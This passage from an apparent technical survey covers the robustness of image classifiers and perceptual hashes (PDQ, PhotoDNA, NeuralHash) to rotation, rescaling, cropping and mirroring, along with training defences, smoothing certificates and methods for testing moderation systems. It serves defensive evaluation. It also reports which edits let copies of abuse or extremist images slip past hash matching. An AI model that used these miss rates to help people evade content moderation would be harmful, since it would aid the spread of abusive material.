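| Rotate by 20 degrees | 64.1 | 70.6 | 91.9 | 79.1 |
| Shift by 10% of the width | 94.5 | 84.0 | 85.8 | 82.3 |
| Shift by 20% | 93.6 | 81.7 | 48.3 | 49.3 |
| Blur, 3 pixels wide | 35.1 | 69.5 | 98.6 | 88.0 |
| Blur, 5 pixels wide | 17.8 | 35.1 | 93.1 | 75.1 |
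| Blur, 7 pixels wide | 15.4 | 24.7 | 62.4 | 58.4 |

Training mostly did not improve accuracy on rotated images. On CIFAR-10, the trained network was less accurate than the ordinary one at 5 and 10 degrees and more accurate only at 20. On MNIST, the trained network was less accurate at every angle. The only clear gain was against blur on CIFAR-10.

Accuracy at a given angle depends on both the clean accuracy lost through training and the further accuracy lost through rotation. On CIFAR-10, a 20-degree rotation lowered accuracy by 30.7 points for the ordinary network and 13.8 points for the trained one. Training therefore made the network less sensitive to rotation, but it also lowered clean accuracy by 10.4 points, and the benefit starts to outweigh that loss somewhere between 10 and 20 degrees. On MNIST, training lowered clean accuracy and also made the network more sensitive to rotation,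 with the same 20-degree rotation lowering accuracy by 7.0 points for the ordinary network and 13.7 points for the trained one.

Hu and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that adversarial training doesn't yet protect against a large enough radius, and that a larger one should also cover these edits. The other is that a Wasserstein ball is too broad, and limiting it to the smoother movements they propose would bring the training images closer to the edits that matter.

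Their MNIST results give some support to the second explanation. A 5-degree rotation moves a digit by a distance of about 0.5. At that budget, their attack reduced the trained network to 41% accuracy, yet the network classified 91% of the rotated digits correctly. The gap is wider for ordinary networks, which keep 98.5% accuracy under the rotation but, in the tests by Wu and colleagues, fell to 0% under the exact attack at ε = 0.5. Rotated digits are thus among the easier images to classify at their distance. Defending the whole ball would cover rotations that leave total mass unchanged, but it is much harder than defending against rotations alone.

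Distance also doesn't explain the gain against blur, because a 3-pixel blur and a 5-degree rotation both move a CIFAR-10 image an average distance of 0.8 from the original. The gain may come from the entropy term in the training attack, which may have slightly blurred the training images. Hu and colleagues didn't test this, and the lower accuracy under blur on MNIST counts against it.

### Training on rotated and shifted pictures

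If the developer knows which changes to expect, the simplest defence is random augmentation, which rotates and shifts every training picture by a random amount. Engstrom and colleagues compared it with worst-of-10 training, which runs the network on ten randomly rotated and shifted copies of each picture and trains on the copy with the highest loss. This takes about six times as long as ordinary training. Training on the highest-loss copy from a full grid of rotations and shifts would take hundreds of times as long.

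The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under the 775-point grid search over rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of about 10% of the width.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.3 / 26.0 | 92.6 / 2.8 | 76.0 / 31.4 |
| Random, up to 30 degrees | 99.5 / 95.8 | 90.0 / 58.9 | 66.0 / 32.9 |
| Random, up to 40 degrees | 99.3 / 97.0 | 88.8 / 61.7 | 66.2 / 33.9 |
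| Worst of 10, up to 30 degrees | 99.5 / 97.3 | 91.3 / 69.2 | 76.1 / 52.8 |
| Worst of 10, up to 40 degrees | 99.4 / 97.9 | 91.0 / 71.2 | 74.6 / 50.2 |

Random augmentation nearly solved the problem on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the network trained this way was slightly more accurate on randomly rotated and shifted pictures (90.9%) than on upright ones (90.0%), but the grid search still found a damaging setting for about 41% of the pictures. Random draws seldom hit the few settings that fool the network on a given picture, so training rarely corrects those errors. Worst-of-10 training is more likely to hit these settings because it keeps the most damaging of ten draws.

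On ImageNet, random augmentation lowered clean accuracy by ten points and raised worst-case accuracy by less than two. Worst-of-10 training raised worst-case accuracy by 21 points without lowering clean accuracy. Training on a wider range of changes than the test used, with rotations of up to 40 degrees, helped slightly on CIFAR-10 but reduced worst-of-10 accuracy on ImageNet.

Using gradients to find the training rotations would take less computation than searching a grid. Engstrom and colleagues report that an earlier defence of this kind, by Kanbak and colleagues, seems to work less well than worst-of-10 training. They attribute this to the many low peaks in the loss.

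Networks trained with black corners did worse on mirrored corners, and vice versa. Choosing the fill at random for each training picture largely fixed this, with results close to those of the better single-fill network.

### Voting over altered copies

A developer can add some protection without changing the network. Engstrom and colleagues made several copies of each incoming picture, rotated each copy by up to 15 degrees, shifted it by up to 5% of the width, and returned the most common label. If an uploader has chosen one of a few damaging angles, most of the copies will be rotated away from it.

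Combining the vote with worst-of-10 training gave the best worst-case results: 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. On ImageNet, random augmentation alone reached 34% and worst-of-10 training without the vote reached 52.8%, so most of the gain came from training. The vote added more on CIFAR-10, where the best trained network reached 71.2% without it.

Voting can lower accuracy when a network handles rotation badly. With an ordinary MNIST network, it lowered worst-case accuracy from 26.0% to 18.8%, probably in part because a picture already rotated by 30 degrees may end up at 45 degrees in some of the copies. Because the draws are random, the same picture can also receive different labels on different submissions, which gives an uploader a reason to try again. A tester should therefore submit each picture several times.

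Voting suits commercial models that the user can't retrain. Niu and colleagues applied the same principle when they combined GPT-4o's answers on four rotated copies of an image, although they asked about the angle rather than the object.

### Penalising inconsistent answers

Worst-of-10 training pushes the network toward the correct label on a rotated picture. It doesn't directly require the network to give the same output for the rotated and upright versions. The method of Yang and colleagues, invariance-inducing regularisation, adds that requirement to the loss:

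$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)+\lambda\,D\big(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x')\big)$$

Here x′ is the rotated copy, D measures how much the two outputs differ, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.95 for the upright picture and 0.55 for the rotated one. Both labels are correct, but the penalty still pushes the two outputs together, which moves the rotated picture away from the boundary where its label would change.

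Yang and colleagues report that the penalty removed about a fifth of the remaining worst-case errors on CIFAR-10 without additional computation. They also prove that, with unlimited data, robustness to a group of transformations such as rotations need not reduce accuracy, provided the transformations leave the correct label unchanged. With finite data, clean accuracy can fall, as it did by ten points with random augmentation on ImageNet, so developers still have to measure it.

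### Networks with built-in symmetry

Another option is to design a network whose answer can't change under certain movements. For quarter turns, averaging is enough. If R turns a square picture by 90 degrees and f gives a score for each class, the developer uses

$$\bar f(x)=\tfrac14\big[f(x)+f(Rx)+f(R^2x)+f(R^3x)\big]$$

Turning x by 90 degrees only reorders the four terms, so the answer stays exactly the same. Networks with built-in rotation symmetry apply this idea in every layer. They use each filter in several orientations, so turning the picture turns the internal features in a predictable way, and they combine the orientations at the end.

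The guarantee doesn't extend to a 10-degree rotation. A network can include more orientations, but rotating by anything other than quarter turns requires interpolation, so the symmetry becomes approximate. Too much symmetry can also remove information needed for the task. A 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, so a digit classifier with exact half-turn symmetry can't reliably tell them apart.

The designs from 2025 and 2026 described earlier have similar limits. The Alias-Free ViT's guarantee covers only whole-pixel shifts, and the translation-invariant network helped little with rotation. The DINOv2 test showed that removing the positional encoding from a vision transformer isn't enough to restore rotation symmetry.

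Yang and colleagues found that their penalty gave higher worst-case accuracy than networks designed for spatial symmetry, so building in symmetry isn't always the best choice, even where it applies.

### Why interval bounds fail in a Wasserstein ball

All the trained defences above can fail on images not covered by any search. A certificate rules this out for a given picture and budget. Many certificates for per-pixel changes rely on interval bounds. This method starts with the lowest and highest values each pixel can take, calculates the resulting range for every unit in the first layer, and continues layer by layer through the network. If the correct label scores highest throughout the final ranges, no allowed change can alter the prediction.

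With an l-infinity budget of 2/255, every pixel starts with a narrow range. Wong and colleagues explain that the range is not narrow for a Wasserstein ball. Even a small budget is enough to move all the mass at one pixel to its neighbours, or to fill that pixel from them, so each pixel can reach its minimum or maximum value.

In a grey picture of 32 by 32 pixels, all with the value 0.5, each pixel holds 1/1,024 of the mass. Moving that mass to the next pixel gives a transport distance of about 0.00098, so any one pixel can become black or white within a limit of ε = 0.001. The interval for every pixel therefore runs from 0 to 1, and together these intervals cover all possible pictures.

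The ball doesn't contain all those pictures, because the budget allows only about one such move at a time. Interval bounds don't account for this limit because they treat each pixel separately. For example, a unit that adds up all the pixels always equals 512, since moving mass doesn't change the total, but interval bounds give it a range from 0 to 1,024. Wong and colleagues conclude that certificates for Wasserstein changes need a different technique.

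### Wasserstein smoothing

Levine and Feizi published such a technique later in 2019. It builds on randomized smoothing, in which a classifier labels many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common label. A small change to the picture only slightly changes the distribution of noisy copies, so a label with a large majority must remain the most common.

Levine and Feizi first describe each change by the net flow of mass between neighbouring pixels. If two images are a Wasserstein distance ρ apart, measured in steps along the grid, some set of flows whose absolute values add up to ρ turns one into the other. This converts a Wasserstein limit on the image into a limit on the sum of the flows' absolute values, called an l1 limit.

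They then add independent random noise to every flow, drawn from a Laplace distribution with standard deviation σ. The probability density of a noise value η is proportional to

$$e^{-\sqrt2\,|\eta|/\sigma}$$

Changing the flows by a total of ρ can raise or lower the density at any point by a factor of at most $e^{\sqrt2\rho/\sigma}$. The probability that the classifier returns any given label on a noisy copy can therefore change by at most that factor.

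Finally, suppose the winning label has probability p, so all other labels together have 1 − p. In the worst case, p falls by that factor while 1 − p rises by it. The winning label stays ahead if

$$p\ \ge\ e^{2\sqrt2\,\rho/\sigma}\,(1-p)$$

To convert from grid steps to a radius ε in straight-line distance, Levine and Feizi set ρ = √2 ε. Solving for ε gives the certified radius

$$\epsilon=\frac{\sigma}{4}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

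With σ = 0.01 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.0115. For colour pictures, the method adds noise to the flows in each channel separately, and the same formula holds as long as each channel's mass stays fixed.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Levine and Feizi used 1,000 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 10,000 to find a lower limit for p with 95% confidence. The resulting certificate is statistical and applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network. The smoothed classifier can decline to answer when the vote is too close.

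A simpler method adds noise to each pixel directly and converts the resulting l1 certificate into a Wasserstein certificate. Its best median radius on MNIST was 0.0062, less than half of what noise on the flows achieved. Levine and Feizi explain the difference by considering a square patch k pixels wide, whose total brightness may help to identify a digit. Pixel noise adds k²σ² to the variance of that total. Noise on the flows inside the patch cancels out, so only the flows across its edges add variance, 4kσ² in total. For a patch 10 pixels wide, that is 40σ² instead of 100σ².

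### Certified radii against a 5-degree rotation

The median certified radius is the largest radius at which at least half the test images are both classified correctly and certified. The best values were 0.0132 on MNIST and 0.000223 on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Noise σ | Accuracy of smoothed classifier | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.005 | 98.7 | 0.0101 |
| MNIST | 0.01 | 98.0 | 0.0132 |
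| MNIST | 0.02 | 94.0 | 0.0095 |
| MNIST | 0.05 | 74.2 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.00005 | 87.0 | 0.000101 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0001 | 83.4 | 0.000179 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0002 | 77.6 | 0.000223 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 61.7 | 0.000127 |

More noise allows a larger radius for the same p but also makes the copies harder to classify, which lowers p. The radius therefore peaks at a moderate noise level.

In the rows with the least noise, the number of copies seems to limit the radius. If all 10,000 copies receive the same label, the lower limit for p is about 0.9997, and the formula gives a radius of about 2.03σ. For σ = 0.005 that is 0.0101, the same as the median in the table. The radius grows only logarithmically with the number of copies, so a million unanimous copies would increase it by a little over 50%.

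Rotating an MNIST image by 5 degrees moves it an average Wasserstein distance of 0.5, which is 38 times the best median certified radius. If distance grows in proportion to the angle, that radius covers a rotation of about an eighth of a degree. Certifying a distance of 0.5 would require noise of about σ = 0.25, even if the classifier gave all 10,000 noisy copies of an image the same label. At σ = 0.2, the smoothed classifier's accuracy had already fallen to 31.8%.

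For CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi divide a colour picture by its total brightness over all three channels, so their distance is an average over the channels, weighted by brightness. Hu and colleagues report a distance of 0.8 for a 5-degree rotation, which could be an average or a sum over the channels. The rotation is about 3,600 times the certified radius if 0.8 is an average, or about 1,200 times if it is a sum, since the corresponding average is then about 0.27. Either way, the certificate covers rotations of at most a few thousandths of a degree.

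The smoothed classifier may be more robust than its certificate proves. On MNIST, the median distance at which an attack fooled the classifier was about 100 times the median certified radius. But Levine and Feizi used the original attack by Wong and colleagues, which misses many damaging images, so the true gap is probably smaller. Under that attack, adversarial training was more robust than smoothing at large budgets.

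### Certificates for angles and scales

A certificate for rotation can make its promise directly in degrees. Suppose the smoothed classifier rotates each picture by random angles with Laplace noise and takes a vote. If rotations combined perfectly, turning the picture by α degrees would only move the centre of the noise by α. The argument used for flows would then give

$$\alpha\ \le\ \frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt2}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

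For noise with a standard deviation of 14 degrees and p = 0.95, the certificate would cover rotations of up to about 14.6 degrees. The range is much larger because the noise affects one parameter, the angle, instead of thousands of separate flows.

Rotating a digital picture twice doesn't give exactly the same result as rotating it once by the total angle, because each rotation interpolates the picture again and may cut off more of its corners. A certificate that ignores these errors isn't valid for the picture the classifier receives.

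A tester can certify a range of angles by checking closely spaced ones and proving that the classification can't change between them. At each angle, the tester rotates the picture, obtains an l2 certificate for the result, and calculates how far the picture can move in l2 distance before the next angle. If the certificates cover all the gaps, they cover every angle in the range. Interpolation causes no error in the proof because each check starts with a single rotation of the original picture.

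In a greyscale picture of 32 by 32 pixels, with bilinear interpolation and a border that fades smoothly to black, a point that moves by d pixels changes in brightness by at most √2 d. Over the whole picture, a rotation of 0.005 degrees therefore causes an l2 change of at most about 0.05. If a tester checks every 0.01 degrees from −30 to 30, every angle in that range is within 0.005 degrees of a tested one, so each of the 6,001 tested angles needs a certified l2 radius of about 0.05. With 10,000 noisy copies per angle, this takes 60 million classifications per picture. If the certified radius were 0.5, the tester would need about a tenth as many angles.

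The same calculation for rescaling gives roughly 1,200 scales between 0.9 and 1.1. Checking every combination of angle and scale would require about seven million pictures, so this direct approach is practical only for one parameter, or for two parameters over a small range.

Li, Weber and colleagues (2021) used a method of this general kind in *TSS: Transformation-Specific Smoothing for Robustness Certification*. They separate edits that combine exactly, such as Gaussian blur, from those that involve interpolation, such as rotation and scaling. For the second group, they sample the parameter range and bound the error between samples. On ImageNet, they certified 30.4% accuracy for all rotations of up to 30 degrees, well below the 56% that Engstrom and colleagues measured under attack, although that attack also included shifts. The two figures measure different things, because the 30.4% also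 covers angles that no search has tried.

Interval methods can also work for rotation. Wu and colleagues list *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, by Balunovic, Baader and colleagues (2019), among the certificates for spatial transformations. The paper's method calculates upper and lower limits for each pixel as the angle varies and passes them through the network. Over a small range of angles, a pixel can't change from black to white, so the limits remain useful. A developer can split a large range into small pieces and certify each one.

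A certificate for rotation covers only the changes included in its proof. It may not hold if the rotation uses a different interpolation filter or border fill, or if the rotated image is then saved as a JPEG.

### Matching the defence to the threat model

| Expected change | Suitable defence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental tilts and shifts within a known range | Random augmentation | Rare damaging angles |
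| Repeated uploads with chosen rotations and shifts | Worst-of-10 training, then a vote over copies | Edits outside the training range |
| Rotations or shifts sent to a model the user can't retrain | A vote over copies | Models that misread most of the copies |
| Quarter turns or whole-pixel shifts | A network with that symmetry built in | Angles and shifts in between |
| Small local movements that nobody has listed | Adversarial training with an exact Wasserstein attack | Rotations of more than a fraction of a degree |
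| Any rotation or rescaling within a range, with proof | A certificate for the angle or scale | Other edits and other image software |
| Any very small movement of mass, with proof | Wasserstein smoothing | Nearly all visible rotations |

A developer should usually start with worst-of-10 training for rotations and rescalings, and include scale among the random settings. Engstrom and colleagues measured gains for rotation but didn't test scale, so the developer can't assume similar gains for rescaling. The consistency penalty is easy to add, since training already produces the rotated copies.

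A classifier that needs protection from both spatial edits and unlisted local changes could be trained on both kinds of image. None of the training studies above combined rotations with Wasserstein attacks, and training on both might reduce clean accuracy more than training on either alone. The tester should run both the grid search and the exact Wasserstein attack on the finished network.

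## Testing content-moderation systems with rotated and rescaled images

Content-moderation systems check pictures in two ways. Hash matching compares each upload's fingerprint with those of pictures that people have already reviewed. A classifier judges new pictures, for example by looking for nudity, violence or hate symbols. Shenkman, Thakur and Llansó (2021), in *Do You See What I See?*, call these "matching" and "predictive" models. The searches over angle, shift and scale can be used on a moderation classifier almost unchanged. Hash matching needs its own test because its ability to find a rotated copy depends on the match threshold as well as the picture.

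Services use hash matching mainly to find known images of child sexual abuse. Scheffler and Mayer (2023), in *SoK*, describe it as a best practice for that purpose and list terrorist content and misinformation among its other actual or proposed uses. Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, cite the Christchurch attack of March 2019 as an example of how people can spread slightly modified copies to avoid exact matching. In April 2019, an Australian law made it a crime for internet companies to fail to report or remove such material. This duty raises the question of how much a copy can be edited before a system should no longer be expected to recognise it.

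### How a picture becomes a fingerprint

An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely when a single bit of the file changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash is a short fingerprint that changes little when the picture looks much the same. PDQ, which Facebook released in 2019, computes and compares fingerprints in four steps:

1. Shrink the picture to a coarse grid by averaging the brightness of small areas.
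2. Transform the grid into a 16 by 16 table of numbers. Each number gives the strength of one broad pattern of light and dark waves. This is the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses.
3. Find the median of the 256 numbers, and write 1 for each number above it and 0 for each of the others.
4. Count the positions where two fingerprints differ. This count is the Hamming distance.

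Two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 of the 256 bits. PDQ's developers recommend treating a distance of 30 or less as a match.

A small example without the transform shows how rescaling and rotation affect the fingerprint. Suppose a picture shrinks to four cells, with brightness 200 and 180 in the top row and 40 and 60 in the bottom row. The median is 120, so the fingerprint is 1100, with a 1 for each cell above the median. A copy at half the size shrinks to nearly the same four averages and has the same fingerprint. A quarter turn clockwise puts 40 and 200 in the top row and 60 and 180 in the bottom row, which changes the fingerprint to 0101. This differs from the original in two of the four bits, as many as an unrelated picture would on average.

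Other hashes follow the same outline. pHash, an older relative of PDQ, usually produces 64 bits. Apple's NeuralHash uses a neural network and produces 96. Microsoft has never published the details of PhotoDNA, but Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, infers its steps from public information. PhotoDNA appears to convert the picture to greyscale, shrink it to 26 by 26 pixels and divide it into 36 overlapping squares. In each square, it measures how strongly brightness rises and falls horizontally and vertically, producing 144 numbers between 0 and 255 in total.

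### Why resizing does less damage than rotation

A perceptual hash first shrinks the image to a small grid, which largely cancels a change of size. A photograph 2,000 pixels wide and a copy 500 pixels wide both shrink to the same grid, with each part of the scene in the same cell. Only very small copies lose detail that the grid would have kept.

Rotation moves the scene relative to the cells. On a grid 26 cells wide, a 5-degree rotation moves the middle of each side by 1.1 cells and the corners by 1.6. Cropping also moves the scene, because the software stretches what remains to fill the grid. Cropping 5% from every side moves points near the new edge outward by about 1.3 cells.

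Mirroring a picture usually changes about half the bits in a hash that uses the cosine transform, so the copy's hash is as far from the original's as an unrelated picture's would be. Half of the transform's wave patterns look the same in a mirror and the other half swap light for dark, so half of the picture's coefficients stay the same and the rest change sign. Each bit records whether a coefficient is above the median, which is usually close to zero, so a change of sign usually flips the bit.

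### Choosing the pictures and the threshold

Very few people may lawfully handle the material these systems are built to find. Dalins and Boudry worked for the Australian Federal Police, so their team could test PDQ on 225,887 images from real investigations. Other testers need lawful substitutes, and the choice of substitute affects the results. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel looked for pairs of different pictures with identical NeuralHash fingerprints. They found no such pairs in a set of photographs without people, but 12 in a set of 202,599 celebrity faces. Testing only on photographs without people would have made NeuralHash look safer than it is for pictures of people.

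The tester should fix the threshold before measuring any misses, starting from the rate of false matches that the service can accept. If q is the chance that two unrelated pictures match and the database holds N fingerprints, then

$$\text{expected false matches per upload}\approx N\,q$$

Even a very small false-match rate q can be too large. *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (McKeown and Buchanan, 2022) compared about 50 million random pairs of photographs. If a tester saw no false matches in that many independent pairs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate would still be 3 in 50 million. Steinebach cites a database of 300,000 images at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity. At that rate, checking uploads against the database would flag almost 2% of innocent ones.

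Calculating the rate from a formula is quicker than measuring it but more error-prone. If the bits of a NeuralHash fingerprint were independent, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel would have expected to hash about 12 trillion faces before two different ones shared a fingerprint. They found the first such pair after about 70,000. The bits depend on one another, probably because faces have similar layouts.

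Official figures need the same care. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel quote a 2023 European Commission report that puts PhotoDNA's false positive rate at no more than "1 in 50 billion". They trace the estimate to a 2019 report by Hany Farid, who helped to create PhotoDNA, and object that he doesn't explain how he derived it. Their own test at a Euclidean distance of 150 found one false match among about 20 billion pairs of faces. If the official figure counts pairs, a single false match is too little evidence to contradict it. If it counts uploads, the two rates are far apart, because one false match in 20 billion pairs would mean about one in 68,000 uploads against a database of 300,000 faces.

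The tester should also measure false matches between different pictures after editing. When McKeown and Buchanan added the same black border to unrelated photographs, the average share of bits that differed between the photographs' pHash values fell from 0.49 to 0.43, so the hashes became more alike. The black corners of rotated pictures may have the same effect.

### Miss rates for each edit and for the worst edit

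With the threshold fixed, the tester edits each stand-in picture at several strengths, such as rotating it by 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 degrees and rescaling it to a quarter, half and twice its original size. The tester should also re-save one copy without any other change as a control. The miss rate of an edit is the share of copies that no longer match their originals.

As in the worst-of-k search, the tester then counts a picture as missed if any of its copies escapes detection. The miss rates of single edits don't determine this worst-edit miss rate. In an invented example, a tester applies 12 edits to each of 1,000 pictures, and each edit causes 20 misses, or 2%. If the same 20 pictures fail every time, the worst-edit miss rate is also 2%. If every edit fails on 20 different pictures, 240 pictures have at least one copy that escapes, and the rate is 24%. If the failures are independent across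 edits, it is about 21.5%. With only "2% per edit" in a report, readers can't tell where in this twelvefold range the share of pictures that a persistent uploader could get past the system falls.

### Measured results for resizing

McKeown and Buchanan found that enlargement changed the fingerprints least among the four edits in the next table. They edited 250,000 Flickr photographs and compared each copy with its original. The table gives the average share of fingerprint bits that differed.

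| Change | PDQ | pHash | NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge to 1.5 times the size | 0.024 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Shrink to a 96-pixel thumbnail | 0.072 | 0.025 | 0.081 |
| Crop 5% from every side | 0.326 | 0.169 | 0.061 |
| Mirror | 0.498 | 0.490 | 0.282 |
| Unrelated picture | 0.500 | 0.490 | 0.497 |

PDQ's recommended threshold for a match is a difference of at most 30 of the fingerprint's 256 bits, or 0.117. Enlarged copies differed from the originals by about six bits on average, well within the threshold, although only 1.6% kept exactly the same fingerprint. Thumbnails were closer to the threshold, and PDQ would miss roughly one in 20 if their distances follow a bell curve. Cropped copies were so far outside the threshold that PDQ would miss nearly all of them.

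PDQ had similar results in the police test. At a threshold of 30, it matched almost every copy that Dalins and colleagues had shrunk to 256 pixels on the longer side. It matched most copies at 128 and 64 pixels but missed many of the smallest ones.

Steinebach tested PhotoDNA on 2,000 similar-looking photographs of cheerleaders, which he shrank to 400 pixels and then resized to 200, 300 and 500 pixels. At a Euclidean distance threshold of 150, about 98.7% of the resized copies matched. Copies that he only resaved at the same JPEG quality matched 98.8% of the time, so resizing itself caused almost none of the misses. On 40,000 more varied photographs, most of them 640 pixels wide, PhotoDNA missed 1.7% of copies resized to 300 pixels at the same threshold.

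His crops show why a tester should state an edit's strength relative to the picture's size. Removing nine rows and nine columns made PhotoDNA miss 84% of the 400-pixel pictures but only 13% of the larger ones. The two sets also differ in content, which may explain part of the gap.

### Measured results for rotation

In *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024), Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues resized and rotated 1,000 ImageNet photographs by random amounts. The table shows the percentage of copies whose fingerprints changed by at least the stated share of bits. A service that used that share as its threshold would miss that percentage of copies.

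| Threshold | PhotoDNA, resized | PhotoDNA, rotated | PDQ, resized | PDQ, rotated | NeuralHash, resized | NeuralHash, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99 | 100 | 27 | 100 | 22 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 55 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 96 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 98 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 31 |

NeuralHash's 31% does not show robustness, because a threshold of 0.4 would match about one unrelated pair in 20, based on the spread that McKeown and Buchanan measured. Even at 0.3, the threshold that Madden and colleagues emphasise, an innocent upload would match about 150 entries in a database of 300,000. At any threshold that a service could use, NeuralHash missed almost every rotated copy in this test.

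The rates are weak evidence of how the hashes perform on slightly tilted photographs. If the angles had covered the full circle evenly, about 28 of the 1,000 copies would have been within 5 degrees of upright. Dalins and colleagues, who rotated their images by random angles from 1 to 359 degrees, found that PDQ's performance fell sharply only beyond about 5 degrees. Yet in the test by Madden and colleagues, at least 40% of the PDQ bits changed in every rotated copy, which suggests that few of their angles were small. A test in small steps from 0 to 10 degrees would show the angle at which each hash starts to fail.

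### Why the studies disagree

PhotoDNA's measured robustness to resizing depends on the threshold. Madden and colleagues state that all three hashes were robust to resizing, which is true at a threshold of 0.3, but they also list resizing among PhotoDNA's weaknesses, which fits the results at 0.1 and 0.2. Steinebach found almost no effect from resizing.

Different distance measures probably explain much of that gap. Steinebach compares the fingerprint's 144 numbers by value, so a change from 127 to 128 counts as 1. Madden and colleagues compare the same fingerprint as 1,152 bits. In binary, 127 is 01111111 and 128 is 10000000, so the same change counts as 8.

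Studies also define a copy differently. Steinebach recommends a PhotoDNA threshold between 150 and 175, where he found no false matches and about 99% of resized copies still matched. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report that PhotoDNA missed 24.1% of near-duplicates at 150 and 17.8% at 175. But their near-duplicates include photographs with different colour filters and photographs of the same person in a very similar pose, which may be separate shots, so these figures are not miss rates for resized or rotated files.

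The disagreement about false matches has more to do with sample size. Steinebach's cheerleader test covered about two million pairs, and the first false matches appeared between distances of 200 and 225. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel compared about 20 billion pairs of faces and found one false match at a distance of 144, and 32 by a distance of 175. Detecting rare events takes a large sample, so the larger test is the better guide for setting a threshold.

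Madden and colleagues attribute their more favourable results for deliberate, optimised changes to stricter limits on visible distortion, on the number of queries and on the distance that counts as a success. Their distortion limit is a per-pixel l2 limit, which they removed for the rotation and resizing tests. The two sets of results therefore come from different threat models.

These hash tests each apply a list of edits or limit per-pixel change, and none uses a Wasserstein budget. McKeown and Buchanan mention the earth mover's distance, but as a way to compare two fingerprints, not two pictures. A small Wasserstein budget might be a weak test of a hash that begins by averaging blocks, because moving mass within a block leaves its average unchanged. Only movement between blocks can affect the fingerprint.

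### Repairs and their cost in false matches

A service can store or compute fingerprints for several orientations of each picture. PDQ's software can produce eight, for the four quarter turns and their mirror images. Extra fingerprints make searches slower and give unrelated pictures more chances to match. With k orientations, the expected number of false matches per upload rises from Nq to as much as kNq.

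Hashing an image in eight orientations catches quarter turns and mirroring but not most tilts. If a hash tolerates 5 degrees either way, quarter turns cover only 11% of all angles, and covering the full circle takes 36 orientations, or 72 with mirror images. A service that only needs to handle tilts of up to 15 degrees could use three. Dalins and colleagues also tried the eight PDQ hashes on cropped images, and the closest one still differed by about 57 bits on average. Matching those images would have required a threshold near 60, twice the recommended one, which they warn would increase false matches.

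Normalising the orientation avoids the extra fingerprints. McKeown and Buchanan describe a hash called ForBild that turns each picture so that its darkest corner is in the same position. This works for quarter turns, but if two corners are almost equally dark, a slight edit could change which is darker. The method also doesn't correct a 10-degree tilt.

Changing the distance measure can help without changing the stored fingerprints. McKeown (2025), in *Beyond Hamming Distance*, reports that an alternative measure completely removes the mirroring weakness of hashes based on the cosine transform. This is plausible because mirroring changes the bits in a regular pattern instead of destroying the information. A service that switched measures would need to measure false matches again and set a new threshold.

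Another option is to count a match if either of two different hashes finds one. The combined miss rate is then at most the lower of the two miss rates, and the combined false-match rate is at most the sum of the two false-match rates. Combining hashes only reduces misses if they fail on different copies. In the test by Madden and colleagues, PDQ and PhotoDNA both missed every rotated copy at a threshold of 0.3, so combining them would not have helped. Requiring both hashes to match gives fewer false matches but more misses.

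Training on rotated pictures could improve learned hashes, as Madden and colleagues suggest for NeuralHash. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) compares NeuralHash with a newer hash, DinoHash, on a million images and finds DinoHash significantly more robust to the transformations tested. The comparison varies the threshold over its full range, which is fairer than choosing one value. However, the paper calculates the false-match rates from a formula because they were too small to measure. NeuralHash's results on faces are a reason to check such formulas against real pictures.

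Steinebach cites a June 2023 Microsoft note about a PhotoDNA update that handles mirroring and rotation. Madden and colleagues still found in 2024 that PhotoDNA failed almost completely on rotated images, perhaps because their copy lacked the update. A tester should test the version that the service runs and record exactly which one it is.

### Testing moderation classifiers and multimodal moderators

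A moderation classifier usually gives each picture a score, and the service acts when the score passes a cutoff. As with hashes, the tester should use unaltered pictures to set a cutoff that gives an accepted rate of false alarms, then keep it fixed. The tester should apply the edits to both forbidden and permitted pictures, since a rotation may also push a harmless beach photograph over the cutoff.

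Overall accuracy is a poor summary of a moderation system's performance. Shenkman and colleagues point out that if extremist material is very rare, a program that labels everything "not extreme" can be 99.9% accurate. They recommend precision, the share of flagged pictures that do break the rules, and recall, the share of rule-breaking pictures that the system flags. The tester can report the miss rate, which is one minus recall, for each edit and for the worst edit of each picture.

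Shenkman and colleagues list subtle rotations and blurs among the changes people use to evade automated analysis. Research on general image classifiers supports the concern, but its error rates don't apply directly to moderation systems. A nudity classifier is trained on different images from an ImageNet network and has fewer classes, and either difference could make it more or less sensitive to rotation.

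Rescaling is likely to matter most when the forbidden content is small. Suppose a hate symbol is 60 pixels wide in a photograph 2,000 pixels wide. If the classifier shrinks every input to 224 pixels wide, the symbol ends up less than 7 pixels wide. The tester should report miss rates by the size of the symbol after shrinking. Rotating a picture of a swastika may change how reviewers judge it, because the symbol's direction and tilt can help to distinguish a Nazi emblem from a Hindu or Buddhist symbol.

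Some services may moderate pictures by giving a multimodal model the picture and a written rule. The tester should use the same rule and permitted answers for every copy of the picture, and count refusals separately from decisions. The earlier tests of GPT-4o on shifted pictures used general questions and an older model, so they don't measure how often a multimodal moderator misses prohibited pictures.

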